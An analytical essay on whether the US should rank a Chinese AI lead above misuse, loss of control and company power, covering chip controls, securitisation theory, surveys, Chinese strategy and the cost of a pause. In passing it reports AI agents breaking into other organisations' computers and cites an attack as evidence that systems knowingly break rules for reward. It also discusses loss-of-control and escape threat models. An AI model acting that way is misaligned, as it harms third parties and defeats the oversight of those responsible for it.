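The United States needs China's help to limit the misuse of AI. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that is good at hacking, the United States can't get the copies back, however far ahead its own AI is. Beijing could ask its developers to test such models before release or hold back the most dangerous ones. It would probably want something in return, most obviously access to better chips, because open models spread Chinese influence. But Bessent said after Shenzhen that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

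The pace of development is also missing from these descriptions. Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the industry would eventually need governments to cooperate worldwide, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development. The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the dialogue to cover even comprehensive AI governance. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

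## Does the evidence support putting China first?

Bessent's claim that a Chinese lead is the biggest risk from AI can be tested against the US government's conduct, since officials should be most willing to use compulsion against the danger they fear most. It can also be tested against what China is trying to do with AI, on which there is more evidence than the speeches suggest.

### The eight cases compared

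| Case | Danger named | Whose conduct caused it | Tool used | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' rankings | China gains the lead; some also list human control | China's government and developers | Threat assessments, speeches | No duty on anyone |
| Silicon Valley's argument | China gains the lead | China's government and developers | Lobbying, campaign money | No duty on anyone |
| Chip controls | China gains the lead | Chinese buyers, and the sellers and data centres that supply them | Export licences, Entity List | Yes, on sellers and data centres |
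| Open models and distillation | Copying, dependence, misuse | Chinese developers, and American companies that choose their models | Accusations, an advisory, exclusion of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Mostly no; the exclusion binds agencies |
| The Pentagon and Anthropic | Dependence on a supplier | Anthropic, by refusing two uses | Presidential ban, two supply-chain-risk designations | Yes; one designation remains in force |
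| Mythos and Fable | Misuse by foreign spies | Anthropic, through a gap in its safeguards | Export-control letter, then agreed commitments | Yes, for 18 days |
| Agent incidents | Loss of control | OpenAI and Anthropic | White House accord, task force, inquiries | The accord, no; the FTC can demand documents |
| US–China talks | Accidents and misuse | Developers or users in either country | Dialogue, incident channel | No |

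Officials often seem to use compulsion against China but rely on promises from American developers. Under the chip controls, for example, a company that ships advanced chips to China without a licence risks prosecution, whereas developers whose agents broke into other organisations' computers have signed a voluntary accord.

The other cases fit less well. Officials have responded to distillation mostly with accusations and advice, and nothing obliges Beijing to do what it says in the talks. Even the chip controls apply to Nvidia, its distributors and the data centres that rent out its chips rather than to China itself, so most of the legal duties fall on companies outside China.

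Anthropic is the main exception among American developers, because the Pentagon's exclusion of the company and Lutnick's export letter were both compulsory. But the government has compelled a developer only when it could treat the company as an unreliable vendor or its customers as possible spies. It has not yet imposed a binding duty on a developer because of what its models did on their own.

A gap in the law explains only part of this. No statute clearly lets officials stop a dangerous American model, but President Trump also gave up at least one way of binding developers that he had inherited. In one of his first acts, he rescinded President Biden's executive order imposing basic safety reporting requirements on AI companies (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

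An American company's conduct is at least part of the cause in five of the eight cases. This counts against putting China first but doesn't refute it, because the table covers only past events and China has not yet taken the lead in AI. A Chinese lead could be worse than all the 2026 incidents together, so the ranking also depends on how likely that lead is and what Beijing would do with it.

### How leaders turn a problem into a security threat

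Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitisation in their 1998 book *Security*. In their account, a leader describes an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and asks for measures that the ordinary rules would not allow. If the relevant audience accepts the description, the leader gets those measures and the issue becomes a security issue, whether or not the threat is real.

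Vice President Vance said that if America paused AI development for the sake of safety, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In this description, the nation's freedom is at stake, and that justifies setting aside the caution a dangerous technology would normally get.

Leaders of both parties have accepted the basic claim. Abiri quotes Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, and a May 2025 Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind "everywhere".

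The government's next actions were less consistent with putting China first. It let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which officials would be unlikely to do if they thought Chinese AI threatened the nation's survival. The more unusual measure of 2026 was Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, though he too justified it by naming a foreign enemy.

Warnings about loss of control have had less effect on policy than warnings about China, because Trump, who has the most power to act, rejected guardrails. Securitisation theory helps to explain this difference. It can't show which danger is greater, because a leader can exaggerate a real threat or fail to convince anyone that it exists.

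### What the official documents mean by safety

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) wanted to know what governments do with a threat once they agree it exists. They used the theory to compare official texts on AI from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

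They moved a window of 15 words or short phrases through each set of documents and recorded which terms appeared together. This produced a network in which terms are points and frequent companions are linked. To measure how closely two terms x and y belong together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = ln[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the terms only appear together, and 0 means they appear together no more often than chance would predict. Guo and Zhang also measured how many other terms each term is linked to and how influential it is, meaning how strongly it is linked to well-connected terms.

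| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | risk (0.388) | high risk (0.367) | *anquan*, which covers both safety and security (0.286) |
| Most influential term | education (0.437) | conformity assessment (0.455) | generated content (0.484) |
| Closest companions of "safety" or *anquan* | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | health (0.517), security (0.319) | stability (0.242), evaluation or testing (0.226) |

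Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system whose performance can improve, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. If so, American and Chinese negotiators could agree on "AI safety" without meaning the same thing by it.

The American result is weaker than it looks. Guo and Zhang count "robustness" in only 15 windows. Because the windows overlap, a single use of a term falls into 15 of them, so the word seems to occur just once in the American documents, right beside "safety". The same is true of "reliability", three places away. The published scores imply about 2,000 windows for the whole American network and about 7,400 for the European one. The link between safety and health in the European texts is much firmer because it rests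 on hundreds of windows.

The study measures the words around "safety", not how American officials write about China, so it cannot show whether they put China first. Its most relevant finding is that education, employment, finance, justice and health are the most influential terms in the American network. At least in those texts, officials discussed AI as a matter for ordinary regulation. Guo and Zhang warn that the documents may not match what officials do.

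### What surveys can add

A survey could test the ranking more directly by asking the same people to compare China, misuse, loss of control and company power. The best-known survey of AI researchers, which questioned 2,778 experts in 2023, did not ask for this comparison. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the experts' combined estimate gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and that some 40 per cent of them saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

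More than half also thought there was at least a 50% chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI becoming able to outperform people at most tasks. That supports the belief, shared by Bessent and Silicon Valley, that AI could shift the balance of power. It doesn't support the view that China is the main danger, and the answers on power-seeking AI point to a different danger. The survey is three years old, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of when AI will match people have since become much earlier.

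The University of Pennsylvania poll found little optimism about AI among Americans, but their pessimism could come from fear of China, unemployment or the AI companies. Neither survey questioned security professionals as a group, so neither can show whether Bessent's ranking is common among his advisers.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is the most prominent critic of the race framing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close, that China's leaders had not made it a national priority,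 and that there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They thought the race to AGI was between American companies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds more recent evidence. China's "AI Plus" plan, its most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require.

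The article also reports a story about how the race framing began. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The article says there is still no public sign of such a project, nine years after Altman's claim.

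Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the House China committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. He said China is competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines, as he had a month earlier in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Chinese developers are short of chips and money, so they try to get more out of each chip. Many give their models away to win users. China's manufacturers also give it an advantage in robotics. One of them, Unitree, says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots last year.

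Chan said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and a race to AGI. The difference in spending supports him. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Other evidence supports the concern about China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all talked about reaching AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Their models are only months behind the best American ones. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes them as "doggedly in pursuit" and likely to follow closely if an American laboratory achieved superintelligence. If a Chinese company built such a system, Beijing could take it over even if the government had not planned it.

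China also has what Chan describes as something like a Manhattan Project for chips. Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent of the domestic AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei accounted for about half of that share. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90 per cent or more of the market. The new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Chan thinks Chinese production will probably keep the country's AI industry moving forward, though each chip will remain well behind Nvidia's best. If a lack of compute is the main thing stopping China from racing, this programme could remove that obstacle.

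Published plans are fairly good evidence of what a Chinese ministry or province will spend money on, because officials there work from them. They are weaker evidence of what the leadership might do in secret or decide next year. But a project on the American scale would need enormous data centres, which American agencies could presumably see by satellite, and those agencies have published no evidence of such a project. Judging by what is public, the critics are right that China is not now making an American-style push for superintelligence. They are less convincing if they mean that China could not begin one.

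The critics have interests and loyalties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has funded a lot of work on catastrophic AI risk. The article says the foundation also funded two research groups that helped shape Biden's strategy against China, so its funding doesn't clearly favor one side.

### Which race officials mean

The argument that Beijing is pursuing AI goals other than superintelligence is strongest against the fears of officials and executives who expect superintelligence soon. Many in the Trump administration do not. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese. The evidence of Beijing's other goals strengthens the fear of losing that contest, in which China is a serious competitor. Chan told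 the committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face and that Chinese cloud companies were expanding in poorer countries.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre defend the idea of an AI race with China but broaden it. They call the picture of a single sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete" and count at least five contests, including inventing better models, bringing AI into national security organisations, spreading it through the economy and shaping the technology that other countries use. America can be ahead in one contest and behind in another, so a policy that helps in one, such as selling chips to China, may do harm in another.

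Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won holds only if AI would give the leader a decisive and lasting advantage. Falling behind in robot production or cloud services would hurt America, but the country could recover.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to speed up AI research until the leading country can easily disarm its rivals, perhaps even of their nuclear forces. Supporters of the paper's extinction doctrine expect the same speed and power, but think people will lose control of the system. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power.

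Only the dominance doctrine clearly puts China first. If nobody can control superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it, and loss of control is the greatest danger. If AI develops more like earlier technologies, officials would have to weigh a Chinese lead against misuse, theft and company power. The Chinese lead might still rank first, but they would have to show that. The dispute over China is therefore partly about whether developers can control what they are building, a question that evidence about Beijing's intentions can't settle.

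Law professors Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a lasting lead, arguing that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. Knowledge about AI also spreads through published papers, open models, distillation and engineers who change jobs. Competitors can benefit just from seeing that something works. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built its first reasoning model, but competitors, including DeepSeek, learned from its release that the approach had succeeded.

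They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Such leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Compute is similar in some ways, which is an argument for chip controls, but algorithms are easier to copy.

The evidence so far supports Arbel and Tokson. In an early pitch to investors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. At the end of 2026, Chinese developers are still only months behind. However, the prediction was about later generations of models, and a lead that has been easy to close while people did most of the research might be harder to close once AI does most of it. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow AI-driven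 research, but nobody has yet observed it at full speed.

### The three risks of a race

Even a justified fear of China would not show that racing is the right response. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to the risks that China overtakes it, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of AI. Two of them had already written in *Against racing to AGI* that they did not think such a race was under way. They worry that Washington could start one by insisting that it exists.

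Bessent fears that China will overtake the United States. Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one country can win the race, and that it need not be America. If Beijing is not racing now, American talk of dominance gives it a reason to start. Such talk may already be affecting arguments inside China. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan made it very hard for people there to argue for safety measures.

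A war could begin in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time in a crisis, which might tempt them to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Military power based on AI is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides might expect to win. A government might also attack a rival's project before it succeeded, as predicted in the MAIM proposal. Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war. However, Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computer research, and that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence.

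They consider loss of control the worst risk. A race leaves less time for research on how to control AI, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together. The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. They point to the Hugging Face attack as evidence that present systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. That is good evidence of a control problem, but one far short of the extinction they fear. A 2023 review they quote concluded that it is hard to be very confident either way about that risk.

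Their argument for dropping the race framing is incomplete. If the real race is between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other American developers, they will be under pressure to hurry whatever Washington says about China. Dropping the framing would take away an excuse for weak rules, but new rules would still be needed to remove the commercial pressure.

Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share what it learns about controlling AI, just as it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But sharing this knowledge faces the same objection as sharing tests with Beijing, which is that a more reliable model is also more useful to an army.

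### What a pause would cost

How much of its lead America would use up in a pause like the one Aschenbrenner had in mind depends on whether Chinese developers could keep going without new American models to learn from. As an illustration:

remaining lead = L − p(1 − f)

L is the American lead in months, p is the length of the pause in months, and f is the share of China's pace that depends on new American models. During each month of the pause, Chinese developers advance by 1 − f months. For a pause of six months (p = 6), the remaining lead would be:

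| Lead before the pause | Chinese pace independent of American models (f = 0) | Half of it dependent (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | −2 months (China is ahead) | 1 month |

The two leads, four and eight months, are close to the ends of the range of most recent estimates, but the values of f are only examples. If America started with a four-month lead, it would stay ahead through the pause only if f were more than a third, while an eight-month lead would be enough for any value of f.

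Nobody has measured f. American officials who call distillation the main reason for China's progress imply a high value. Bessent's remark in Dallas implies a value close to 1, and the United States would then lose almost nothing by pausing. Chan's testimony to the House committee implies a lower value, because he said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers have made innovations of their own. Arbel and Tokson's examples suggest a higher value, because a follower also learns from published work and from seeing what succeeds.

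The same number, f, also affects the benefit of going faster. If American developers made six extra months of progress, Chinese developers would gain 6f months. With f at 0.5, the American lead would grow by three months instead of six. A higher f therefore reduces both the lead lost by pausing and the lead gained by speeding up.

The formula leaves out several factors. Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for some time, so f would probably be low at the start of a pause and rise later. The effect would also depend on whether American companies stopped training new models or only stopped releasing them. L differs between fields, but the formula uses a single value. Every leading American developer would have to take part, or the others would continue to set the pace. Developers that paused could keep building data centres and make up some of the lost time afterwards,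 and Chinese companies could also keep building, using Huawei's chips.

The formula also omits Beijing's reaction. China might agree to a pause of its own, or treat an American pause as a chance to get ahead. The formula doesn't account for how researchers would use the six months either. Even a small loss of lead would be wasteful if they had no good use for the time, but giving up the whole lead might be worthwhile if they found a flaw that would have let a much more capable model escape.
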